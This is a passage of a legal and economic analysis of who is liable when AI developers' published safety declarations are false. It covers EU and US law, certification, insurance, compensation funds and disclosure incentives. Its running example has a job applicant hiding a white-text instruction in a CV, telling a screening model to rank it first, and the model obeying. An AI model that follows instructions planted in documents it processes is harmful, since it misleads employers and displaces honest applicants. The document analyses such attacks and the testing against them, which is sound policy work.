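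An employer would have a weaker case than an injured patient, because it would have lost only money. Before buying, it could strengthen its case by asking the auditor to confirm in writing that the employer may rely on the report. Many auditors would refuse or set a low limit on their liability, but the employer could at least judge from the response how confident the auditor is in its own work.

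The EU tightened its medical device rules after the scandal, and notified bodies must now audit device makers without warning at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits and lets the notified body run extra tests, but it doesn't expressly require unannounced audits. Adding this requirement would be sensible. The Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability, so a successful claimant has a reasonable chance of getting paid.

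The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach and protects its verifiers. If a catastrophic risk from a model they had assessed came about, nobody could sue them, except over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection there might be no verifiers, because no small auditing firm could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But a cap on damages would also solve that problem, and verifiers would still bear some financial risk.

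### Whether a certificate should protect the developer

An early version of SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The FRONTIER Act as introduced contains no such defence. DLA Piper notes that Virginia has told state officials to study whether licensed verifiers are feasible, so the idea may return in other states.

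Supporters can argue that developers need a reward for volunteering for certification, because it costs money and exposes their weaknesses. A court judges a developer's tests after something has gone wrong, when the missing test looks obvious, so a developer that has satisfied a competent examiner could reasonably want to know in advance that it has done enough.

A defence based on certification matters only when the claimant would otherwise have won, because a negligence claim already fails if the developer took proper care. Suppose 100 developers apply, ten of them have been careless in a way that will hurt people, and the certifier catches seven. The defence would then mainly protect the three it missed from claims by the people their models hurt. It would also make a lenient certifier more valuable, which is the pressure that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. If legislators combined the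 defence with immunity for the verifiers, an injured person might have nobody left to sue.

US medical device law offers a more careful model, in which legal protection depends on how thorough the check was. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't bring state-law claims over the design of a device that has gone through the FDA's full premarket approval, which took the agency about 1,200 hours per application. In 1996, the Court had refused similar protection to a device that entered the market through a quicker review, which averaged about 20 hours. The model isn't an obvious success, because even the longer review misses faults and the 2008 decision left some badly injured patients without compensation. But it is hard to see why an AI developer should get the same protection for a much lighter check.

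A modest version might work for AI, in which a certificate creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care, but only for the property, version and conditions that the certifier tested. For Model M, the presumption would cover resistance to hidden instructions in English CVs, in the release of 3 November, without outside tools. It would end when the hash changed or the certificate expired, and a developer that withheld evidence from the certifier would never get it. An Illinois audit would create no presumption about hidden instructions, because the auditor wouldn't have looked at them.

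The presumption shouldn't apply to the rejected applicant's discrimination claim, because a vendor can take reasonable care and still sell a product with a disparate impact. Connecticut courts can already give a company credit for its bias testing. A recent outside audit with good results would count for a lot there, but an old audit of a different version of the product would count for very little.

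## Who pays when a declaration is false

An employer that loses money or an applicant who loses a job because of a false declaration would have to sue for compensation. A certificate doesn't entitle either of them to compensation, and the civil penalties that California is seeking from OpenAI would go to the state. The employer's or applicant's chances in court depend mostly on who signed a contract with whom and on whether they were injured or only lost money.

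Suppose the employer advertises for a payroll manager in March 2027. The CV product ranks 300 English CVs, and the employer interviews the top ten applicants. One of them has hidden an instruction in white text to rank the CV first, and the product follows it. The employer hires this applicant, discovers after four months that the qualifications are fake, and loses €50,000 on wages, late tax payments and a second search. The applicant ranked eleventh gets no interview. If each interviewee has a one-in-ten chance of getting the job, and the job pays €8,000 a year more than the eleventh applicant's current one, the lost chance is worth about €800 in the first year.

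The developer was careless but not dishonest when it declared in its entry for Model M that hidden instructions succeed no more than 0.2% of the time. The true rate is 2%. According to the entry, each of the 1,500 test CVs contained a different instruction, but the developer's staff had used 60 instructions, 25 times each. If all CVs with the same instruction give the same result, a model with a true rate of 2% has about a 30% chance ($0.98^{60}$) of completing that test without a failure.

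The employer could sue the person it hired, but someone who got a payroll job by deception may not have €50,000. The vendor and the developer are more likely to be able to pay.

### Proving that the false figure caused the loss

One obeyed instruction doesn't prove the declaration false, so the employer would need to retest. If the system actually obeys 2% of such instructions, a test with 1,500 new CVs should find about 30 cases, far more than the seven that would justify a challenge.

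The employer must also show that its loss resulted from the difference between the declared rate and the true one. If the declared rate is $d$ and the true rate is $p$, the share of successes that wouldn't have happened at the declared rate is

$$1 - \frac{d}{p}$$

For Model M this is $1 - 0.2/2$, or 90%. Civil courts in common-law countries generally ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the loss, so the employer would probably succeed. But if the true rate were 0.35%, the share would be only 43%, and the developer could win even though its declaration was false. On this reasoning, the employer needs the true rate to be more than double the declared one. The formula treats all instructions alike, so evidence about the particular instruction in the CV could change the result.

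### What the contracts promise

The employer's simplest claim is against the vendor. The employer has to prove only that the vendor promised a certain rate, that the rate was false, and that this caused the loss. The promise is usually the hardest part to prove, because many software contracts define the written agreement as complete, which can exclude anything the vendor said in a brochure or a register. An employer that wants to rely on a register entry is therefore safer copying its text into the contract.

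The vendor would then try to recover its payment from the developer, and here the standard terms are much less generous. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement differ in one important respect:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | None; the service comes "as is" | The service will match its documentation in all material respects |
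| Most the developer pays | Fees from the previous 12 months | Same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Lost profits and other indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded, with some exceptions, including gross negligence |
| Claims by outsiders that the developer pays for | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
| Claims by outsiders that the customer pays for | Those about its inputs or prohibited uses | Those about its own application, its content or a breach of the agreement |

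OpenAI defines documentation as whatever it gives the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available". If Model M were sold on those terms, the vendor could argue that a public register entry is documentation and that a misstated failure rate breaks the promise. The developer could reply that "documentation" means technical instructions. The vendor's argument is reasonable, but it wouldn't help with a preview version, because OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) offer no warranties for beta services.

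Even if the vendor's claim succeeds, it might recover little. Suppose the vendor pays the developer €300,000 a year. Someone posts the working instruction online, and 40 of the vendor's customers each lose €50,000 by hiring people who used it. The vendor owes up to €2 million, but under the 12-month cap it can recover at most €300,000, or 15%. The exclusion of indirect losses could reduce that further. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, OpenAI has kept both the cap and the exclusion. Courts generally won't let a company use a cap to escape liability for its own fraud, but the developer of Model M was only careless.

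The promises to cover outsiders' claims can even make the vendor pay for claims against the developer. If the applicant in eleventh place sued the developer over the CV product, the vendor would have to pay for the developer's defence and any damages under terms like OpenAI's, without the cap. Under Anthropic's terms, the vendor covers claims related to its inputs, which would include a doctored CV. The vendor wouldn't have to pay to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law, so a regulator's finding that the declaration was illegal could save the vendor a lot of money.

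Both companies send most disputes to arbitration. For Anthropic's customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, the arbitration takes place in Dublin. Arbitration is usually private, so an arbitrator could find the entry for Model M false without the registrar or the other vendors finding out. Legislators could fix this by requiring developers to report such findings to the register.

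### Suing the developer for careless words

The employer has no contract with the developer, so it can't enforce any promise the developer made to the vendor. In English and American law, it could sue for negligent misstatement if it can show that the developer owed it a duty of care, and no contractual cap would limit that claim.

The English rule comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. An advertising agency asked whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference. The client then went out of business, and the agency lost more than £17,000. The judges accepted that a person who gives information can owe a duty of care without a contract, if they take on responsibility for it and should know that the other person will rely on it. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".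 A developer could try to protect itself by putting the same words in its register entry. English courts can now set aside an unreasonable disclaimer, though they do so less readily between businesses.

American courts had already worried about how many people might sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was insolvent, and gave the importer 32 copies to show to others. A company lent the importer money after seeing a copy, and later sued the accountants. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because it would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The lender could still try to prove fraud.

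*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) is harder for an employer to overcome, because it concerned a statement that the law required. Caparo bought shares in a company, then took it over, and alleged that the audited accounts had reported a profit when the company had made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditor owed Caparo no duty of care. The law required the audit so that shareholders as a body could supervise the company's management, but Caparo had used it to decide what to buy. The auditor could foresee that investors might read the accounts, but that wasn't enough to create a duty to them.

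A public register has the same problem, because the developer can foresee that employers will read the entry for Model M but can say that it filed the entry for regulators.

US courts often use a middle position from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law that binds a court only if the court adopts it. *Negligent Misrepresentation*, a text on Arizona law, describes the rule as covering false information that someone supplies in the course of business to guide others in their business transactions. The claimant must prove carelessness and justifiable reliance, as Moffatt did in the Air Canada case. Section 552(2) limits who can claim. The supplier must have intended to guide the claimant or a limited group that includes the claimant, or have known that the recipient would pass the information on to that person or group. The claimant must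 also have relied on the information in the transaction the supplier had in mind or a substantially similar one.

Courts have reached different results when applying this limit. *Economic Harm*, a set of cases on a Harvard website, includes one in which an investor relied on an auditor's report about Gulf, a company that later went bankrupt. The Massachusetts court applied section 552 and held that the auditor owed the investor no duty. In a Pennsylvania case on FindLaw, the contractor Bilt-Rite sued an architect it had no contract with, because misleading specifications had raised its building costs. The state's Supreme Court let the claim proceed in 2005. An architect knows that whoever wins the contract will build from the plans, so the group is small and the purpose is clear.

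A register could let an employer tell the developer that it is relying on a declaration. For example, the employer could notify the registrar that it was relying on the entry for Model M when using the model to screen English CVs, and the registrar could pass this on. The developer would then know who was relying on its statement and for what. It could also see how much it might have to pay if the statement were false, and raise its prices or declare a more cautious figure. An employer that read the entry without notifying the registrar would be no worse off than it is now.

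The employer would still have to prove carelessness and justifiable reliance. The 60 reused instructions would help to show carelessness. If the employer bought the product because of a salesperson's demonstration and looked up the entry only after the bad hire, it didn't rely on the entry. If it used the product for German CVs, which the entry didn't cover, its reliance wasn't justified.

A successful misstatement claim might also bring in less money than a contract claim. In contract, a court asks where the employer would be if the declaration had been true, but for a misstatement it usually asks where the employer would be if it had never relied on the declaration. If the employer would otherwise have bought a rival product with the same 2% rate, the developer could argue that the employer would have hired the same cheat anyway.

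### What a mandatory register could change

Section 552(3) extends liability beyond a small known group for anyone "under a public duty to give the information". Such a person can be liable to any member of the class that the duty is meant to benefit, in any transaction in which it is meant to protect them. The rule isn't limited to public officials. If a law required developers to file failure rates to protect businesses that use their models, every such business could be in the class, including an employer the developer had never heard of. A voluntary register wouldn't have this effect because nobody would have a duty to file.

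The court in *Pecenik v. City of New York* explained that a public official can owe a broader duty than a business or professional person, because the official's duty arises from a public duty to a protected class and does not depend on a relationship with the claimant. The registrar itself could therefore face claims if it carelessly published the wrong version of an entry.

Other courts are less willing to award damages. In *SFG Income Fund LP v. May* (2003), the claimants lost money after an Oregon county gave them inaccurate land-use information. They argued that the county had a duty under statute and ordinance to keep accurate records and provide them on request, but the court held that they couldn't recover purely economic losses in negligence. A developer would cite this case if the employer relied on a filing duty alone.

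Whether users have a claim would depend heavily on the wording of the register law. Legislators who want users to have one should say which users the filing protects and in which decisions. If the law's stated purpose is to inform regulators, a court could reject users' claims, as the House of Lords rejected Caparo's. The publication laws in New York and Illinois have clauses that rule out private lawsuits under those laws, and a court might take these as a sign that legislators didn't intend to protect private users.

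A similar question arises in German law. It generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness, but someone who culpably breaks a statute meant to protect others can owe them damages. The health insurer's case over the PIP breast implants depended on that rule.

The applicant in eleventh place gains almost nothing from any of this. Even if a statute named applicants as a protected class, this applicant never read the entry and so did not rely on it.

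### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. Under the corrected text, it applies to products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove only the defect, the damage and the link between them.

Suppose a company uses Model M in an app that reminds patients to take their medicine. An email with a hidden instruction makes the app skip a patient's reminders, and the patient ends up in hospital. The patient can sue both the app's maker and the developer of Model M, as the manufacturer of a defective component. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the court must consider how the maker presented it. If the model's true failure rate is ten times the rate its developer declared, the declaration could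 count against the developer.

The patient doesn't need to know how anyone tested the model. Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose necessary and proportionate evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer is a defendant, its test files would show the 60 reused instructions. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product is defective. The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, for example because the technology is complex. Defendants can rebut both presumptions.

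The attacker's email doesn't excuse the developer, because a hacker's exploitation of a weakness doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026). The developer also can't use its terms of service against the patient, because the Directive forbids contracts that limit what an injured person can claim. The developer could avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, but a test with 1,500 different instructions probably would have revealed it. It could also blame the app's design if the app's maker had switched off a filter.

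Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, so the employer can't. The Directive compensates death, personal injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. That excludes most of what the applicant lost, and a missed interview alone doesn't qualify. An applicant who developed a medically recognised depression could in principle claim, including for earnings lost through the illness, but would have to link the illness to a ranking they never saw.

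The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims outside product liability. According to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026), the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, leaving those claims to national law. EU data protection law may still help an applicant rejected by software without meaningful human involvement.

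### How far countries have got

Member States have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated 3 November, reports that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, another 12 countries had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress. The count apparently predates Germany's act, which appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

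Germany's version goes further on evidence by letting a court order disclosure from suppliers, software providers and market surveillance authorities that aren't parties to the case. A German patient who sued only the app's maker could therefore ask the court to order the developer of Model M to disclose its test records. The developer could refuse to reveal trade secrets, and even an unjustified refusal wouldn't create a presumption of defect, because that presumption applies only to defendants. If a party to the case holds sensitive material such as training data, the court can have an independent expert examine it, and at first only the other side's lawyers see the result.

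Ireland matters because Anthropic and OpenAI both contract with European customers through Irish companies. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that the Irish government expected to meet the directive's deadline but had published no draft law. A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so if a country is late in passing its law, an injured person may have only the old rules and a possible claim against the state.

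The rules will also differ between countries that finish on time. According to Eversheds Sutherland, Finland and Sweden drop the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which makes a presumption easier to obtain. A product already on sale stays under the old rules, but Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring it under the new ones. In the UK, the Law Commission has proposed treating software as a product. Its consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish its final report late that year.

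### Which losses nobody has to repay

| Loss | Contract | Negligent misstatement | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer's €50,000 | From the vendor, if it promised the rate, up to any cap | From the developer, if it owed a duty and the employer relied on the entry | Nothing, since a company can't claim |
| The vendor's payments to 40 customers | From the developer, at most a year's fees | The developer's terms apply the same cap | Nothing |
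| The applicant's lost interview | Nothing | Nothing without reliance | Nothing, since it isn't a listed kind of damage |
| The patient's injury | Whatever the app's terms allow | Ordinary negligence fits better | Compensation from the app's maker or the developer |

The vendor faces the greatest financial risk. It may owe all its customers in full but can recover only a small part from the company whose mistake caused the losses. If it goes bankrupt, its customers will bear the unpaid losses. The app's maker may also recover only part of what it pays. The Directive lets it seek repayment from the developer after paying the patient, but only as national law allows, and the contract between the two companies may limit the amount.

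The applicant is in a worse position, though the amount at stake is smaller. Discrimination law doesn't help, because the product only failed to stop somebody else from cheating, and private employers are generally free to make bad hiring decisions.

### Insurance

Insurance could protect a vendor from bankruptcy, but ordinary policies are becoming less reliable. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wordings for US insurers, published exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, these remove coverage for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from commercial general liability policies. That would matter to the maker of the medicine app, but less to the CV vendor, because those policies don't normally cover a customer's purely financial loss.

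The vendor needs professional liability cover, also called errors and omissions, which pays for claims that its service was faulty. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading to these policies too. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley, which applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". A company whose only product is an AI system would have almost no cover left under that wording. It might argue that such a broad definition is ambiguous, since courts interpret ambiguity against the insurer, but it would have to win that argument after its customers had already sued.

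Many companies may not know that insurers are excluding AI from their policies. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), says that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company aims to supply insurers with better evidence, so she has an interest in saying this, but her claim about controls is plausible for hidden instructions, which don't require anyone to break into a system. Most cyber policies have not adopted AI exclusions, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). They can help the victim of an attack, but they don't automatically cover the company whose AI caused it.

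A few insurers sell cover for AI errors. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re offers up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. The cover available is therefore enough for the €2 million that the CV vendor owes 40 customers, but too small for a catastrophe.

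These insurers often set their prices by running simulations to see how often a system fails. An insurer that did this for the CV product would be a useful check on the declaration, because it loses money if it underestimates the failure rate. An auditor that makes the same mistake loses money only if somebody successfully sues it. Before signing, the employer could ask for proof of the vendor's AI insurance and its coverage limit, and a refusal would be informative.

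Shared models make this business risky for insurers, just as they would for a registrar that guaranteed declarations. A register that named the model inside each product would let an insurer limit how many of its clients build on the same one. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that strict liability for AI agents would discourage their use unless companies had infrastructure to manage and insure the risk. The infrastructure it describes is its own registry, but a list of which products depend on which models would help under any liability rule.

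The vendor's insurer might also reduce or refuse payment if the vendor copied the false 0.2% figure into its insurance application. The consequences of an honest mistake vary by country and policy. The vendor should state in the application that the figure comes from the developer and that the vendor hasn't tested it.

### A compensation fund

Insurance doesn't help the applicant, who has no claim for an insurer to pay, but a fund financed by registration fees could. The Product Liability Directive lets Member States set up compensation schemes, preferably funded without public money, for people who can't recover damages because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. In Germany, the Bundestag has passed a non-binding resolution asking the government to examine a privately funded scheme. Both ideas concern damage from defective products, so a fund that compensates applicants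 for lost interviews would need its own law.

The cost looks manageable. Suppose 1,000 employers use products built on Model M and each receives 5,000 CVs a year. The hireEZ figures suggest that fewer than one CV in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, or at most 5,000 in total. At a true success rate of 2%, about 100 of them would get onto a shortlist, and each would push out one applicant. Paying each of these applicants a flat €1,000 would cost the fund €100,000. Ten of the hidden instructions would have succeeded even at the declared rate, but the fund would pay all 100 applicants because nobody could tell which ten those were.

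A register with 5,000 entries and a yearly fee of €300 would collect €1.5 million. That would cover an ordinary year. But if the working instruction spread online and all 5,000 cheats used it, the fund would owe €5 million, more than three years of fees. It could borrow the difference and repay it with a levy on developers, in proportion to how many products use their models. It should also be able to recover its payments from a company that filed a false entry, so that careful developers don't pay for careless ones.

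The fund shouldn't pay employers or vendors. They can negotiate better terms, buy insurance and run their own tests, and their claims would be far larger. If one in ten cheating candidates got the job, the same bad year would produce 500 bad hires and €25 million in losses. If the fund covered those losses, one false entry could exhaust the reserve, as it could under a state guarantee of safety.

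To identify the right applicants, the employer would remove the doctored CVs from its logs and rerun the ranking. Whoever moved into the top ten would qualify. This works only while the logs exist, so the law that created the fund would have to extend the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs to cover the whole period in which applicants could claim.

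## How the rules change what developers declare and how much users check

If a compensation fund could recover its payments from companies that filed false entries, some companies would check their figures more carefully before filing. Others would word their entries more vaguely or file as little as they could. Employers that expected compensation would have less reason to test a product. Simple arithmetic helps to predict these reactions, and the records of AI companies and clinical trials offer a way to test the predictions.

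### When a false declaration pays

For a company that cares only about money, a false declaration pays when

$$G > qP$$

where $G$ is the gain from the declaration, $q$ is the chance that someone detects the falsehood, and $P$ is the penalty, including any damages and lost customers.

Suppose a false declaration raises a company's sales by 0.1%, and half of the extra revenue is profit. The table compares the extra profit with the largest possible fine, assuming the declaration breaks a rule that carries that fine.

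| Company | Gain | Largest fine | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with $10 billion in revenue, California | $5 million | $1 million | Even 100% isn't enough |
| Developer with just over $500 million in revenue, California | $250,000 | $1 million | 25% |
| Developer with $10 billion in revenue, EU | $5 million | $300 million | 1.7% |
| CV vendor with €20 million in turnover, EU | €10,000 | €600,000 | 1.7% |

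The EU fines rise with turnover, so the same small chance of detection deters a large company and a small one. California's maximum fine is the same for every developer, so it deters the largest ones least. The vendor has only one product, so its gain could be much more than 0.1% of sales. If a false claim about selection rates won it 10% more business, it would gain €1 million, and a €600,000 fine couldn't deter it even if detection were certain.

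California has also asked a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from its alleged misconduct. Such an order helps only when the state catches the company. If the chance of detection were 5%, the developer in the first row would keep its $5 million 19 times out of 20.

The formula also applies to careless testing, if $G$ is the money a developer saves by testing badly. Model M's developer reused 60 hidden instructions, which gave its test about a 30% chance of a clean result. Suppose another 1,440 instructions would have cost €20 each, or €28,800 in total. With a €1 million penalty and a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty for skipping them is about €15,000, so skipping them saves money. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is almost €30,000 and the better test is cheaper.

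### How far an employer should believe a declaration

Suppose 60 out of 100 CV products have the property an employer wants, such as resistance to hidden instructions. Vendors declare it for 95% of those 60, which makes 57 true declarations, and for half of the other 40, which makes 20 false ones. An employer that chooses a product with a declaration then has a 57 in 77 chance, or 74%, of getting the property. If an audit stops half of the false declarations and none of the true ones, the chance rises to 57 in 67, or 85%. The auditor needs a reason to report bad results, and the auditors in Gujarat lacked one while the plants they audited chose and paid them.

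The declaration helps only because vendors of bad products make it less often. If a law required every vendor to file and nobody checked the entries, all 100 might declare the property, and the employer would be back at 60%.

### Why silence should be bad news

In the same example, 23 vendors declare nothing, and only three of their products have the property, so silence is a fairly strong warning. Economists have argued that it should be even stronger. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) sets out the best-known version of the argument, and Paul Milgrom reached a similar conclusion that year.

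Suppose five vendors know the gap between their products' pass rates for men and women, and the gaps are one, two, three, four and five percentage points. If all five keep quiet, an employer will assume the average, three points. The vendors with gaps of one and two points then gain by publishing proof. Employers now know that the silent vendors average four points, so the vendor with a gap of three publishes as well. The last two average 4.5 points, so the vendor with a gap of four also has a reason to publish. Only the vendor with a gap of five stays silent, and employers can infer that its gap is the largest.

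The argument holds only if every vendor knows its own figure and employers know that it does. Suppose there are also ten vendors that have never measured their gap, and employers expect a gap of three points from each. The vendors with gaps of one, two and three points still publish. The vendors with gaps of four and five look better by staying silent, because employers can't tell them apart from the ten that don't know, and the 12 silent vendors average 3.25 points. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, give this explanation for why companies can keep bad news to themselves even when buyers are rational.

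Real buyers are also too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player could show or withhold information. These players tended to show good news and withhold bad, and many of the players they faced weren't sceptical enough when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Employers that buy CV software seldom get such feedback, since they rarely learn how many doctored CVs got through. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds, in a theoretical model, that even a small share of buyers who always assume a product is safe reduces companies' incentive to disclose voluntarily.

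### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Polinsky and Shavell show that requiring vendors to publish whatever they know can backfire, because a company that must publish bad results has less reason to look for them.

Suppose a vendor hasn't measured its gap, thinks the five values above are equally likely, and loses €10,000 in profit for each point of gap that employers expect. If it is allowed to keep quiet, employers will assume a gap of 3.25 points unless it publishes. If a test finds a gap of one, two or three points, publishing the result lowers that estimate by 2.25, 1.25 or 0.25 points. If the test finds four or five, the vendor keeps quiet and the estimate stays at 3.25. On average, the test lowers the estimate by 0.75 points, which is worth €7,500, so the vendor will run it if it costs less than that.

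When vendors must publish their test results, employers know that a silent vendor hasn't tested, so they assume the average result, three points. A test will also find three points on average, and the vendor must publish whatever it finds. The vendor therefore expects to gain nothing from the test and won't pay for it. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, the test still has some value because the company can adjust its price to the result, but less than when the company can keep the result private.

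Either rule can be better for society. A duty to publish makes better use of the tests companies have already run, while voluntary disclosure leads to more tests and gets more of the good results to buyers. The paper gives no simple way to tell which effect is larger. It shows that companies under a duty to publish usually have too little reason to test, because buyers get part of the benefit. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the company's gain from the information is exactly half of society's.

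The register that McKernon and colleagues proposed in 2024 would have this weakness, because developers would have to submit their tests but wouldn't have to run any. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the problem disappears if the government can control how much companies find out, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this well. For hidden instructions in CVs, a regulator could at least require the 1,500 tests.

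Liability for harm changes the result only if it is strict. If a company pays only when it has been careless in making the product, a careful company expects to pay nothing and has the same reasons to avoid testing as before. If the company must pay for all harm, however careful it was, buyers don't need to know the risk to decide whether to buy, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. AI developers' liability is capped, so they are far from having to pay for all harm.

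### Why protected users stop testing

An employer should test a product if the loss it expects to avoid is larger than the cost of the test. Suppose one in ten employers with a bad product makes a €50,000 hiring mistake each year, so the average loss is €5,000. A test costs €690, made up of €90 for computing and €600 for staff time, and it detects nine out of ten bad products. If 26% of declarations are false, the test is worth about €1,170, so the employer should run it. If an audit has already cut the share of false declarations to 15%, the test is worth about €670, which is less than it costs, so the employer can reasonably skip it.

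Compensation also leads the employer to stop testing, but for a worse reason. If a guarantee repaid 80% of the loss, a bad product would cost the employer only €1,000 on average. Even without the audit, the test would then be worth only about €230 to the employer, so it would stop testing. The hiring mistakes would still happen, but someone else would pay for most of them. Polinsky and Shavell note that consumers also take too little care when they know they will be fully compensated.

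When users run fewer tests, companies also take less risk by filing false declarations. If each of 1,000 employers has a 1% chance of testing the product and reporting the result, at least one will almost certainly do so. If each has only a 0.01% chance, the probability that any of them will is about 10%.

When nearly all declarations are true, employers therefore have no reason to test, and when they stop testing, false declarations become profitable. With the figures above and no compensation, the two effects balance when about 15% of declarations are false, because a test is then worth exactly what it costs. In this simple model, a larger fine doesn't change that share and only reduces the amount of testing needed to deter companies. Lowering the share requires cheaper tests or a testing rate that doesn't depend on employers, such as random retests by a registrar.

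A duty to make reasonable checks restores some of the employer's incentive to test. Polinsky and Shavell recommend a defence of contributory negligence, under which the company doesn't have to pay a user who failed to take proper care. If the employer loses its compensation by skipping a worthwhile test, the test is again worth €1,170 to it.

A second benefit of the defence is that companies will tell users facts that help them take care, even unfavourable ones. A company that has to pay for harm to all but careless users wants its users to be careful. The developer of Model M, for example, would have a reason to warn vendors that instructions hidden in a file's metadata succeed 3% of the time, so that the vendors could delete the metadata before scoring a CV.

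If the duty to check were vague, the vendor's lawyers could almost always find a check the employer had missed. The employer might then pay for pointless tests or give up on claiming compensation. The law should set out a short list of things only the employer can check easily, and leave tests of Model M itself to a laboratory. The employer could compare the version and settings of its product with those in the entry, confirm that the entry covers the language of its CVs, and count the applicants the product selects. Applicants should have no duty to check.

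### What AI companies choose to disclose

The theory predicts that companies will leave out information when buyers don't punish silence. The best available measure of this for AI developers is the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published by researchers at Stanford and other universities. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover topics from training data to the effects of a model after release. They asked companies to submit reports about their practices and gathered the information themselves for the six scored companies without a report. A score measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is, as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes. It also doesn't measure whether the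 disclosures are true.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. On many indicators, companies haven't followed the expected pattern, in which those with good news publish it and push the others to do the same. IBM disclosed six items that no other company disclosed. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which would help users judge whether a high test score reflects ability or memory.

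Companies tend to publish evaluations of their models, but Wan and colleagues found that they often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. In the formula, developers are publishing claims while keeping $q$ low.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. This explanation fits the scores, but it is a guess about motives. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, openness currently depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

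Business customers may lead developers to disclose more, perhaps because they ask harder questions before they sign, as the theory would predict. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others for transparency about the data, computing power and other resources behind their models. But four companies is a small sample, and more open companies may find it easier to sell to businesses.

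The trend over time is harder to interpret. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. In 2024 the researchers kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports for the first time, and every company they had scored before published something new. Direct, public requests evidently led companies to disclose more, even without a law. The researchers changed the indicators in 2025, which may explain part of the fall, but some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

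### What happened in clinical trial registers

Clinical trials are a better test of legal duties, because researchers can count who complies. Researchers register a trial and state its *primary outcome*, the main result they will use to judge the treatment, such as survival after one year. This resembles a developer declaring its threshold before testing. A 2007 US law also requires the sponsor, the organisation responsible for a trial, to post the results of certain trials on the register ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome.

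DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the whole register in September 2019 for *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 40.9% had reported on time, and 63.8% had reported at all. The on-time share had stopped improving in July 2018. They excluded doubtful cases, so they probably accused few sponsors wrongly, but they didn't examine the quality of the results.

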